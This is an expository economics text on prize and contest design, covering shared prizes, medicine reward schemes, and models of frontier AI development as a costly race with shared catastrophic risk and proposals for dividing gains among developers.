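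These experiments measure different decisions, so their results don't conflict. When the contestants are fixed, sharing the prize tends to reduce their spending. When people can choose whether to enter, sharing attracts weaker contestants who would have had little chance of winning outright. A single prize gives contestants more reason to try something that will probably fail but could beat everyone else. A sponsor therefore has to decide whether overspending, low participation or a lack of new ideas is the main problem.

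### When several prizes increase effort

A sponsor can sometimes get more effort by offering several prizes instead of one. In *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2018) show that the number of prizes that maximizes effort depends on the kind of luck contestants face. In their model, identical contestants choose how hard to work, luck raises or lowers their results, and the sponsor pays them by rank. A little more effort changes a contestant's pay only if it moves them past a rival, so prizes have the most effect at ranks where results are close together.

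When luck has light tails (extreme results are very rare), the top results are usually close together, so a single prize works best. With heavy tails, the leader is often so far ahead that a little more effort would not change who comes first, and prizes for lower ranks give contestants a better reason to work. If luck follows a power law, as book sales and firm sizes roughly do, it is best to reward everyone except the person in last place.

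The effect can be large. Suppose ten contestants compete for a fixed sum, and luck is equally likely to take any value within a range. According to Drugov and Ryvkin's formulas, a small increase in effort adds nine times as much to a contestant's expected winnings with a single prize as with nine equal prizes. Suppose instead that luck follows a power law in which the chance of exceeding a given level falls by three-quarters each time the level doubles. The same increase in effort then adds about 2.3 times as much with the nine equal prizes as with the single prize.

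Rising costs of effort can also favour several prizes. In a 2001 model by Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela, contestants have different abilities that only they know. A single prize brings out the most effort if each additional unit of effort costs no more than the last, but several prizes may be better if it costs more. In 2020, Dawei Fang, Thomas Noe and Philipp Strack studied identical contestants whose performance doesn't depend on luck. They found that if costs rise in this way, giving equal prizes to everyone but the worst performer produces the most effort on average. Unequal prizes encourage contestants to alternate between very high and very low effort, which costs more than steady effort with the same average.

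Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023) point out in *Choosing Your Own Luck* that contestants can often take risks without changing their effort, for example by choosing an unusual design. When they can choose their risks freely, a winner-take-all prize produces at least as much effort as any other division, whatever the cost of effort. If each additional unit of effort costs more than the last, effort is the same however the prize is divided. The case for several prizes therefore depends on whether contestants can freely choose their risks.

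All of these models solve for the division that produces the most effort. In a race where firms already spend too much, the extra effort that several prizes would produce can be a reason to avoid them.

### Sharing the prize and hiding progress

Sharing the prize can also help when contestants might give up too soon. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies a sponsor that wants a particular invention but does not know whether it is possible. As in Wu's model, contestants grow more pessimistic as they fail. The sponsor can choose how to divide the prize and whether to tell contestants their rivals' results.

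*Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation* (Deck and Kimbrough, 2017) tested a version with two contestants and two rounds. The prize was $40 and each attempt cost $6. The invention had an 80 percent chance of being possible. If it was, each attempt had a 75 percent chance of success in one set of choices. The table shows what a contestant who failed in the first round can expect to win from trying again, assuming both contestants tried in the first round.

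| Rivals' results | Prize | Expected winnings from a second attempt | Is it worth $6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | First to succeed takes all | $3.75 if the rival also failed | No |
| Hidden | First to succeed takes all | $2.34 | No |
| Public | Equal shares for all who succeed | $3.75 if the rival failed, $15 if the rival succeeded | Only if the rival succeeded |
| Hidden | Equal shares for all who succeed | $7.97 | Yes |

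If both contestants fail and know it, they lower their estimate of the chance that the invention is possible from 80 percent to 20 percent, and both give up. If results are hidden, a contestant who failed knows the rival may have succeeded. In that case the invention is possible, and under equal sharing a second success would still earn half the prize. Hiding results does not help under winner-take-all, because a rival who has succeeded has already taken the whole prize.

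Halac and colleagues proved that winner-take-all is the best way to divide the prize when results are public, and that equal sharing is best when results are hidden. Which combination is better overall depends on the details, but hiding results and sharing equally is better if the prize is large enough.

The gain to the sponsor can be small compared with the extra cost. In this example, hiding the results and sharing the prize raises the chance that somebody succeeds from 75 percent to almost 80 percent. The contestants spend an average of $4.80 more, partly on repeating a success that one of them has already had. When their costs are included, the arrangement is worthwhile only if the invention is worth more than about $102, which is over two and a half times the prize.

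Deck and Kimbrough had 56 participants make decisions under all four arrangements. At a 75 percent chance of success, participants were about 60 percentage points more likely to try again when results were hidden and the prize was shared than after two public failures under winner-take-all. Hiding results accounted for most of the difference, because many participants kept trying under hidden winner-take-all even when the theory predicted they would stop. Sharing the prize added about 16 points. At a 25 percent chance of success, where the theory favours public winner-take-all, the two arrangements did not differ significantly.

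### Paying for health gains or doses

Two schemes for medicines pay companies according to what they deliver. The Health Impact Fund, which the economist Aidan Hollis and the philosopher Thomas Pogge proposed in 2008, would let a company register a new medicine if it agreed to sell it worldwide at about the cost of making and distributing it. Each year for ten years, the company would receive part of a fixed annual fund, in proportion to its medicine's share of the health gains from all registered medicines. The original proposal called for at least $6 billion a year. Assessors would measure health gains in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health.

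If registered medicines produced 20 million QALYs in a year, a fund of $6 billion would pay $300 per QALY. A company responsible for 1 million would receive $300 million. If it produced one more QALY, it would gain about $285, all of it at the expense of the other companies. This would still be business stealing, but it would do little harm if the extra year of health were worth more than it cost to provide. Because registration would be optional, companies could stay out when payments were low, which would leave more for those that joined.

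The fund is still a proposal, and its greatest difficulty would be measurement. A company could exaggerate how many patients took its medicine, test it on those most likely to benefit, or promote it to people it would barely help. Assessors would also have to estimate what would have happened to patients without the medicine. Rivals would have a reason to challenge exaggerated claims, since every dollar paid to one company would leave less for the others.

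Donors have funded an advance market commitment, which is a promise to subsidise a product once companies can supply it. In 2007, Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Gavi, an international organisation that helps poorer countries obtain vaccines, ran the scheme. The target was 200 million doses a year, and a manufacturer that promised to supply a certain share of that for ten years could receive the same share of the money.

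GSK and Pfizer signed the first contracts in 2010. Each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent of the target, and could therefore earn $225 million in subsidies. The scheme capped the ordinary price at $3.50 a dose and added a subsidy of $3.50 to the early doses. At that rate, the $225 million would cover about 64 million of each company's 300 million doses. Later contracts committed much of the remaining money, and the Serum Institute of India joined as a third supplier in 2020.

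Unlike the Health Impact Fund, this scheme paid a fixed amount per dose up to a limit. One manufacturer's promise to supply doses did not reduce another's payment unless the money ran out, so there was less business stealing than under a proportional prize. But GSK and Pfizer had largely developed their vaccines before they signed, so the money did more to secure a supply of existing vaccines than to start new research. Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières also objected that the subsidies were too generous.

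Doses are much easier to count than health gains but are a cruder measure. Once a vaccine met the scheme's minimum standard, its manufacturer earned no more per dose for making it more effective. A manufacturer could also have held back capacity in the hope of a better price, which is one reason the scheme required firm ten-year supply commitments.

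## Frontier AI as a race: excess spending and excess speed

In the races described so far, a patent office or a sponsor decides who gets the reward. Nobody does this in frontier AI, the development of the most capable AI systems. A company can patent a particular method, but no patent covers the most capable model, and a rival that builds an equally good one can sell it. Companies still spend as if they were racing for a prize, because they expect the market to reward whoever leads.

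### What the leader can expect to win

The prize is the profit from leading the market. The Bank for International Settlements, which coordinates the world's central banks, suggests in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* that companies invest so heavily partly because they expect a few firms with superior technology to dominate. A lead might last because AI systems help with AI research, so the company with the best model may also build the next one fastest.

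The leader also may not keep much. In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) argue that models are becoming interchangeable and that market power lies with the companies that build AI into their customers' work, because switching is costly for those customers. Their argument relied partly on capabilities levelling off, which has not happened, but the point about customers doesn't depend on it. Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) adds that large models lack the network effects that gave older online platforms their monopolies.

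*The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, also finds that open models have consistently caught up with the frontier within months. Society therefore gains only a few months' use of a better model from a developer's lead, however many years of market leadership the developer hopes to gain. The institute nevertheless argues that the United States and China are in a true winner-take-all race, because they are competing for global power as well as profit.

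For the companies, the market looks more like the patent races that Thompson and Kuhn called "Winner Takes More". A company that finishes second can still sell its model and may lead the next round. The winner-take-all formulas therefore probably overstate the reward for being first, unless one company's lead is permanent.

### What the companies spend

The BIS expects the five largest hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres, to spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related investment in 2025 and 2026 together. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) puts the 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle above $700 billion, with about three-quarters, or roughly $525 billion, going to AI infrastructure.

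Some of these companies are spending more than they bring in. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) notes that Google's early plan for 2026 was to invest $185 billion, against a cash flow of $165 billion the year before. It compares AI companies to students who pay for ever more education to outrank each other, and argues that most of them will not recover the cost.

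These totals include some spending that is not part of the race. A data centre can train new models, but it can also serve customers of existing ones, and hyperscalers sell computing power to many other businesses. To measure the waste, we would have to estimate how much the companies would invest if they did not have to worry about their rivals.

### The BIS estimate of overinvestment

*The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper published in July 2026, provides such a model. In it, companies compete for a few dominant positions, and as in Loury's model, each ignores how its investment reduces its rivals' chances.

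Splitting a prize between two winners can reduce wasteful spending without eliminating it. Suppose four equal firms enter a lottery contest for one position worth 100. They spend 75 in total. If there are instead two positions worth 50 each, and the three firms that miss the first compete for the second with the tickets they have already bought, total spending falls to about 58, which is still more than half of the combined prize.

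The BIS paper bases its model's values on company accounts and disclosed deals. Under cautious assumptions, companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, so one dollar in three is excess. If demand for AI responds less to price, they invest around three times the efficient amount, so two dollars in three are excess. A likely reason is that extra capacity then pushes prices down quickly without attracting many new customers, so a company that expands gains mostly at its rivals' expense.

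If these ratios applied to the whole $1 trillion, the excess would be between about $330 billion and $670 billion. The loss to society would be smaller, because excess investment still produces something. In the slow version of the running example, two firms spent 1.8 times the efficient amount, but overspending by 20 reduced the surplus by only 7.

The paper also covers a cost that the patent models leave out. AI companies borrow to invest and own stakes in one another. In a common arrangement, a hyperscaler buys shares in an AI developer, which commits to buying computing power from the hyperscaler. If revenue disappoints, companies may have to sell specialised chips when few others want them, and the resulting losses grow with their debts. Committing money early in the hope of a head start makes such a bust more likely. One company's failure could also spread to others through these financial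 links.

The BIS annual report applies a contest model of this kind to total commitments of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. The industry's revenue, net of investment and debt costs, shrinks as commitments grow and can turn negative if AI proves half as productive as expected. This calculation covers only the companies' gains and losses, so the industry could lose money and still benefit its customers.

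The estimate also depends on the market having room for only a few leaders. If Kshirsagar and Chen are right that it has room for more, companies may be spending heavily to win positions that will never be very profitable. Their investors would then lose money even without business stealing.

### A risk that the racers share

Excess spending mainly harms the racers and the people who finance them, but excess speed could harm everyone if it leads companies to build systems they cannot control. Suppose three developers each have 100 at stake, and one can move faster by adding one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three stakes. This creates an expected loss of 1 for each developer, and the public may lose far more, but the developer that speeds up has no financial reason to count the losses of others.

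*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines this shared risk with a contest for market leadership. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each AI company, or lab, chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and customers use the rest.

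Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs choose, so a lab that does less research now will have more computing power when it reaches the later stages. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent therefore delays the finish by only about four months, from 18 months to about 22.

Danger comes both from using a capable model and from training a stronger one. Safety research reduces both dangers, and a year of it at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. Delay gives safety research time to accumulate, but it also adds months of exposure to risk. Gan calls the net benefit the "value of a month", which is the reduction in cumulative hazard from taking one month longer. Cumulative hazard is the sum of each month's chance of catastrophe, given that none has happened yet.

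A lab that finishes before its rivals is more likely, but not certain, to win the commercial prize. In the main version, each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55 percent of the time.

### When a lab will accept a month of delay

A racing lab slows down only if the value of a month is at least

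Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The symbols have these meanings:

- N is the number of labs, three in the main version.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or the cost of waiting a month for the same payoff. Gan sets it at 0.25 percent.
- κ is the sensitivity of the contest to arrival dates. Its value is 0.075 per month.
- π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize. Gan assumes 50 percent.

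The formula follows from comparing what one lab gains and loses. Suppose every lab ends with a business worth 1, and the winner gets an additional 3. Before the contest, each lab expects 1 plus a one-third chance of 3, or 2. Finishing a month earlier raises its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 0.05, or 2.5 percent of the 2 it expects. Receiving the payoff a month sooner is worth another 0.25 percent, so the total gain is 2.75 percent.

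If the lab slows down alone, however, it removes only a third of the hazard that all three could remove together. The value of a month must therefore be three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, for the lab to accept the delay. The effects of business stealing and shared risk multiply here.

If a common rule sets one research share for every lab, all three labs finish together, so no lab's chance of winning changes, and the calculation includes the full reduction in hazard. The labs then lose only r from delay, and they should accept another month whenever it is worth at least 0.25 percent.

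| Arrangement | Value of a month needed to accept delay | Computing power used for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

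The 37 months in the second row is a calculation from Gan's formula for arrival dates. The other figures are Gan's.

In the model, publishing all research findings immediately has the same effect as the common rule. No lab can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each lab's research also moves the whole industry forward, changing the shared hazard and arrival date in the same proportion, so the lab weighs one against the other as the industry would. Gan notes that real publication falls short of this because labs publish late, keep some research private, and may help foreign rivals when they publish.

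### How much depends on the assumptions

The 18 months is an assumption, not a prediction of the model. Gan took it, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan then assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and chose κ to produce that result. The calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a fast race, but does not measure its actual strength.

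How much of the risk comes from the contest also depends on which cause Gan removes first. Going from racing to a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If the contest is removed first, that step accounts for 63 of these points, or 91 percent. If each lab first has to count all the hazard it adds, the chance falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest's share averages 65 percent across the two orders.

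If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20 percent when Gan removes it second, an average of 44 percent. If the chance is below about 12 percent, no value of κ produces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although these do not assume a takeoff as fast as Gan's. Someone who accepts such low estimates therefore needs a different explanation of the labs' speed.

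The 69-month plan maximizes the labs' joint payoff, which leaves out customers who would have to wait for better AI and people whom a catastrophe would harm. Under it, the labs would almost stop their capability research at first. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, the takeoff would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent.

Halving the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates gives a similar result, about 29 months and 49 percent, without any rule on research. The size of the reward for being first therefore matters a great deal in this model.

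### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Each company promised internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It also doesn't limit the speed of development, so each lab in Gan's model still gains as much from going faster as it did before.

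Audits could lead labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. The labs would use some of the extra safety to race faster, raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 percent. The model doesn't cover how well the audits would work, so it can't show that the accord is ineffective as a safety measure.

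A promise by one lab to slow down would also achieve much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs adopted the 0.06 percent research share, its rivals would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, about a quarter as far as it would fall under the common rule.

### What changes with more firms

In Loury's model, each firm spends less when more firms enter. Gan finds the opposite for AI labs, because each additional lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from and reduces the share of the hazard that each lab takes into account. In Gan's model, two labs put 11 percent of their computing power into research, three put in 50 percent, and four put in the maximum of 95 percent. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent to 75 percent and then 81 percent. If each additional lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard,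 individual labs may slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

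When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI. Suppose that AGI has a 40 percent chance of going well and bringing its builder 100, and a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster in which every firm loses 80. The builder's expected result is 40 minus 48, or −8. But if a rival will build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects −48. Each firm therefore does better by joining the race than by staying out, although all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. Dziuda gives the same explanation in the Harris School of Public Policy's (2026) account of the paper.

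This also helps explain why company leaders may warn about AI and ask for regulation while continuing to invest. A rule that binds every firm can benefit each one even if none would slow down alone. Government limits on resources can sometimes make AGI less safe, though. Below the critical number, giving each firm more resources still speeds up AGI but can make it safer, because the firms spend part of the money on safety.

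Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a lab that slows down alone. In their model, if the lab makes a convincing commitment to slow down, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model with three labs, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is more than three times what each lab would have without it, and by speeding up if it is less. In Gan's main version, the prize is exactly three times that amount, so a small slowdown has no effect on rivals.

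### When rivals can see and respond

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period, so no lab can reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. In two papers, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh allow firms to respond to each other, and find that firms can sometimes hold back without a regulator.

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model this problem with two firms that advance their technology until they decide to stop for good. If its rival's technology stays the same, a firm gains from continuing as long as the percentage increase in its future profits exceeds the added risk of disaster. If another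 month of work would raise those profits by 3 percent and carry a 2 percent risk, the firm continues. If the risk were 4 percent, it would rather stop, provided that its rival stopped too.

If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither continues beyond that point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will see this and do the same. If the firms find this out too slowly, there are also outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. When the firms have little trust that their rival is rational, these are the only outcomes.

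When firms trust each other moderately, detecting a rival's decision more quickly can prolong the race, because each firm may prefer to wait for the other to stop first. An early stop becomes possible again only when detection is fast enough.

In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, from September (*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, 2026), firms can pause and resume development. They assume that safety research and institutions improve at a steady rate, and that development is dangerous only when the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of what safety measures can handle. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, advancing only as fast as safety does.

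Suppose that each firm's profits grow by 10 percent a year when both firms advance at full speed, and that safety improves at 60 percent of full speed. Racing then adds 4 percentage points to annual profit growth compared with pacing. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster above 4 percent a year, both firms do better by pacing. They may still race, because a firm that slows down alone falls behind. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the risk is low, may race or pace when it is intermediate, and cannot sustain a permanent race when it is high.

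Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster, and harder when progress is hidden, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival notices. These results qualify Gan's conclusion that a voluntary limit on speed would not hold. Such a limit might hold between two firms if they saw the risk as high and could observe each other's most advanced systems. Gan's conclusion is more plausible when there are more firms, more secrecy or disagreement about the risk.

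### People in a simulated AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more right away, but raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

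The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected players to choose more safely when this risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. Players' general willingness to take risks also did not predict their choices.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that the odds of a player choosing unsafe development were roughly 1.8 times as high when the rival had just done so. Players who were behind also chose it more often than those who were ahead, but the strength of this result depended on which other factors the analysis included. Since the researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

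The result differs from Kassab and Xie's laboratory patent races, in which followers reduced their effort. Catching up cost money in those races, whereas in this experiment the faster choice paid more immediately and its cost came later. An unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, so the experiment leaves out the main problem in the models of AI races. Every pair also competed under the same rules, so the experiment does not show how people would behave if the reward for winning were smaller.

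### Why some of the spending is useful

The argument that AI companies overspend depends on the assumption that much of their investment only moves customers between them. But a company that builds a data centre to keep up with its rivals can still use it afterwards to run existing models, sell computing power or support its other products. Rival developers may also try different methods, which makes some of their parallel research valuable in itself.

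A company can lose money on AI capacity even if the capacity is useful. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) notes that cloud companies invest partly to defend their position, and warns that such investment can destroy value if the new capacity earns low returns. In its formula, yearly AI revenue has to cover running costs, the cost of capital, and the cost of equipment divided by its useful life. Suppose a company spends 300 on equipment, pays 30 a year to run it, and has a cost of capital of 8 percent. It needs revenue of 104 a year if the equipment lasts six years, and 204 a year if it lasts only two.

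*Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, estimates that AI chips remain useful for one to three years, while companies spread their cost over five or six. On that estimate, much of the equipment will lose its value before the companies find other uses for it. Buildings and power connections should last longer, so the argument from other uses is stronger for them.

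Customers' gains are a better reason to doubt that total investment is too high. Caixin Global argues that AI creates far more value than its developers can capture, which would lead companies to invest too little. Underinvestment can happen even in a race, as it did in the slow version of the running example when the discovery was worth 300 to society. BIS economists and those who think investment is too low disagree mainly about how large the gains that developers can't capture are compared with the business that companies take from one another.

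Development can be too fast even when customers gain a lot from it. Large gains mean that people lose more by waiting for better AI, but they don't give a developer any reason to consider the risk it imposes on others. Investment and speed can also change separately. In Gan's model, a common rule moves computing power from research to customers without changing the total, so the same data centres could serve more people while the most advanced models improved more slowly.

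## Dividing the gains among AI developers that finish close together

A rule that makes leading the AI market less profitable has to send the money somewhere else, either to the developers that nearly won or to the public. A tax on the winner can benefit the public without giving the runner-up anything. If two companies swap shares instead, their race can become less intense, but the public receives none of the gains.

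The two kinds of sharing also affect speed differently. In Gan's three-lab model, every lab gets 1 and the winner gets 3 more, and a racing lab delays another month only if doing so reduces cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percent. The table applies Gan's formula to other ways of dividing the same gains, with the rest of the model unchanged.

| Who gets the gains | Value of a month needed to accept delay |
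|---|---|
| The winner keeps the additional 3 | 8.3% |
| The public takes half of every lab's total value | 8.3% |
| The public takes half of the additional 3 | 5.8% |
| The three labs divide half of the additional 3 equally | 4.5% |
| Coming first brings no extra reward | 0.75% |

Taking half of everything a lab earns has no effect on the race, because it halves both what the lab can gain by hurrying and what it would lose in a catastrophe. Taking half of only the winner's bonus slows the labs down. It slows them more if the money goes to the other labs, because each lab then has more to lose in a catastrophe.

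### Four reward rules applied to AI

Since AI has no equivalent of a patent office to name the winner, each rule needs its own way to decide who gets paid.

| Rule | Who pays | What somebody has to measure | Who counts as a near-rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped winner's prize | The winner, which gives up profit above the cap | The winner's profit | No definition needed |
| Public buyout | Taxpayers | The market value of the winning model | No definition needed, since only the winner is paid |
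| Fixed loser's share | The winner or a sponsor | The date each developer passes an agreed test | Any developer that passes within a set time |
| Proportional share | A sponsor, or all developers through a levy | Each developer's performance | Every developer with a measurable result |

A cap on profit slows developers down and reduces the number that enter, because there is less to win. It is efficient if it leaves the winner with about the value of its lead, which may be only a few months' use of a better model. But a company can choose when to report a profit. If its owners lose every dollar above the cap, they give up nothing by spending that dollar on more data centres, so the cap could increase the spending it was meant to reduce. A cap also discourages unusual projects that would pay off only through an enormous success.

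A buyout would not slow this race, just as it would not slow a race for a patent, and Kremer's auction also suits AI poorly. The best-informed bidders would be a few rival developers, which could collude more easily than a large group of drug companies. A model also loses value quickly. If it would earn 10 a month until rivals matched it after six months, a two-month auction would use up a third of its value. Putting a model in the public domain also means publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone could then misuse it. A government could keep the weights secret and sell access at cost, but it would then have to run the service or hire a company to do so.

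A fixed loser's share slows the race without taking money out of the industry. If the winner in Gan's model received 55 percent of the additional 3 and each of the other labs received 22.5 percent, a month of delay would have to be worth only 3.2 percent. But this assumes the losers get paid no matter how late they finish. If the payment has a time limit, a lab that expects to miss it by a few weeks has a strong reason to cut corners.

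Reducing the runner-up's payment gradually doesn't necessarily weaken the incentive to rush. In Gan's model, finishing a month earlier is worth about 1.7 to a lab if the prize is 100. Suppose the runner-up's payment starts at 22.5 and falls to zero over six months. A lab that is certain to come second then gains 3.75 for each month it saves, more than twice the 1.7. If the payment falls over two years instead, each month is worth about 0.9. The payment therefore has to fall over a long period, or a panel has to judge how far each lab had got on the day the winner finished, which would require labs to show outsiders their unreleased models.

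A proportional share avoids any cut-off, and its effect depends mainly on what the sponsor measures. If the sponsor divides a fund by scores on capability tests, developers will compete for it about as hard as for a prize of the same size. If the sponsor measures safety research that other developers can use, they will compete to produce that instead. As in the laboratory contests, a proportional prize would probably attract weaker entrants and favour cautious methods. The extra entrants would be a drawback if Gan is right that more labs make the race more dangerous.

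### Developers that care more about winning than profit

All of this assumes that developers want money. Naudé and Dimitri (2020), in *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, built an early model in which each team instead tries to maximise its chance of winning, provided it does not expect to lose money. A team that spends x while its rival spends y wins with probability

a x/(b + x + y)

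Here a is the highest chance the team could ever reach, and b measures how hard the research is for that team.

For example, suppose the prize is 100 and the stronger team has a = 0.5 and b = 10. It spends 40, which gives it a 40 percent chance of winning and no expected profit. A weaker team with b = 20 could break even only if total spending stayed below 30, so it stays out. Naudé and Dimitri concluded that few teams will ever compete seriously for AGI, and estimated that about half a dozen were doing so at the time.

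Naudé and Dimitri then added an intermediate prize for an advanced system that falls short of AGI. If this prize is worth 20 and the team has the same chance of winning it, the team raises its spending from 40 to 50, and its chance of reaching AGI rises to about 42 percent. Spending rises because the team has to do research to earn the intermediate prize, and it spends as much on trying to win as it expects to earn. A loser's share lowers spending in Loury's model, because a firm collects it when its rival wins.

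Naudé and Dimitri still recommended intermediate prizes, because they wanted a few well-funded teams that would invest in a safe result. They acknowledged that such prizes make public control more urgent. If the main danger is speed, their result is a reason not to offer these prizes.

To control the result, they also proposed a tax on the winner that rises with how dangerous its system is. In the example, a tax of 50 percent reduces the stronger team's spending from 40 to 15, and a tax of 80 percent makes it give up. Their other proposal was public procurement, in which one or more governments order the system, set safety requirements and coordinate the companies that build it. European Union rules already allow public bodies to form such "innovation partnerships" with companies. Naudé and Dimitri accepted that buying AGI this way would amount to nationalising it.

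They also warned that if an AGI produced inventions and its owner could patent them all, the prize for building it would be far larger and would attract more teams. They left this problem for later research.

Developers' motives greatly affect spending in the model. If the stronger team wants profit while the weaker one wants only to win, the stronger team spends 8 and the weaker one enters and spends 22. Some AI developers may resemble the weaker team, because their founders believe the world will be safer if they finish first. Paying such a company for coming second could simply give it more money for the next round.

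### Promises that developers have already made

In 2020, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, under which an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became extremely large. The threshold could be, for example, 1 percent of world output, which is more than $1 trillion a year. The promise has a low expected cost because most companies will never earn that much.

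A promise to give away part of any very large profit could reduce spending on a race. Suppose the winner has a 90 percent chance of earning 50 and a 10 percent chance of earning 550, for an average of 100. If it has promised to give away half of anything above 150, the average falls to 80, and two firms in the fast race spend about 40 instead of 50. The money given away would go to the public, and the runner-up would receive nothing. No major developer appears to have signed such a clause.

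OpenAI once had a similar limit. From 2019, its investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company. *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public* reports that the company's restructuring removed the cap and left the nonprofit with a 26 percent stake. The stake may be worth more to the public than the cap if OpenAI is moderately successful, because the cap would never have taken effect. But the nonprofit's percentage stays the same however successful OpenAI becomes, so the stake does less than the cap to reduce the appeal of total victory.

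OpenAI also promised in its 2018 Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. With a constant hazard rate, an even chance within two years corresponds to a rate of 0.35 a year and an average wait of almost three years, so OpenAI would have had to step aside long before the rival finished.

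Such a promise could prevent the most dangerous part of a race, when rivals are close together and nearly done. It could also make projects race to reach the trigger earlier, since the first to reach it would lose a major competitor. The Charter left the terms to case-by-case agreements, so it did not give OpenAI a specific share of the gains for helping. It also did not cover a near tie, in which two projects meet the condition at once and each thinks the other should stop.

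It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise to step aside for another project still stands. The *November update* from the campaign group Not For Private Gain lists it, along with the rest of the Charter, among the commitments that survived OpenAI's restructuring. In April 2026, chief executive Sam Altman published a new statement of the company's values, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Euronews (2026) reported that the statement does not mention stepping aside and allows OpenAI to change the principles as long as it is open about it. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

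### Owning shares in a rival

Two developers can also share the reward by owning part of each other. The loser then benefits automatically because its shares in the winner rise in value, so nobody has to define a finishing line or decide who came close.

If the owners of two firms in the fast race swap 45 percent of their shares, each group owns 55 percent of its own firm and 45 percent of the rival, and total research spending falls from 50 to about 14. A cash agreement to split the prize 55 to 45 would cut it to the efficient level of 9. The share swap reduces spending slightly less because the owners also share costs, so each group pays only 55 percent of what its own firm spends. Swapping half the shares would bring spending to exactly 9, because each group would then own half of both firms, which in practice would be a merger.

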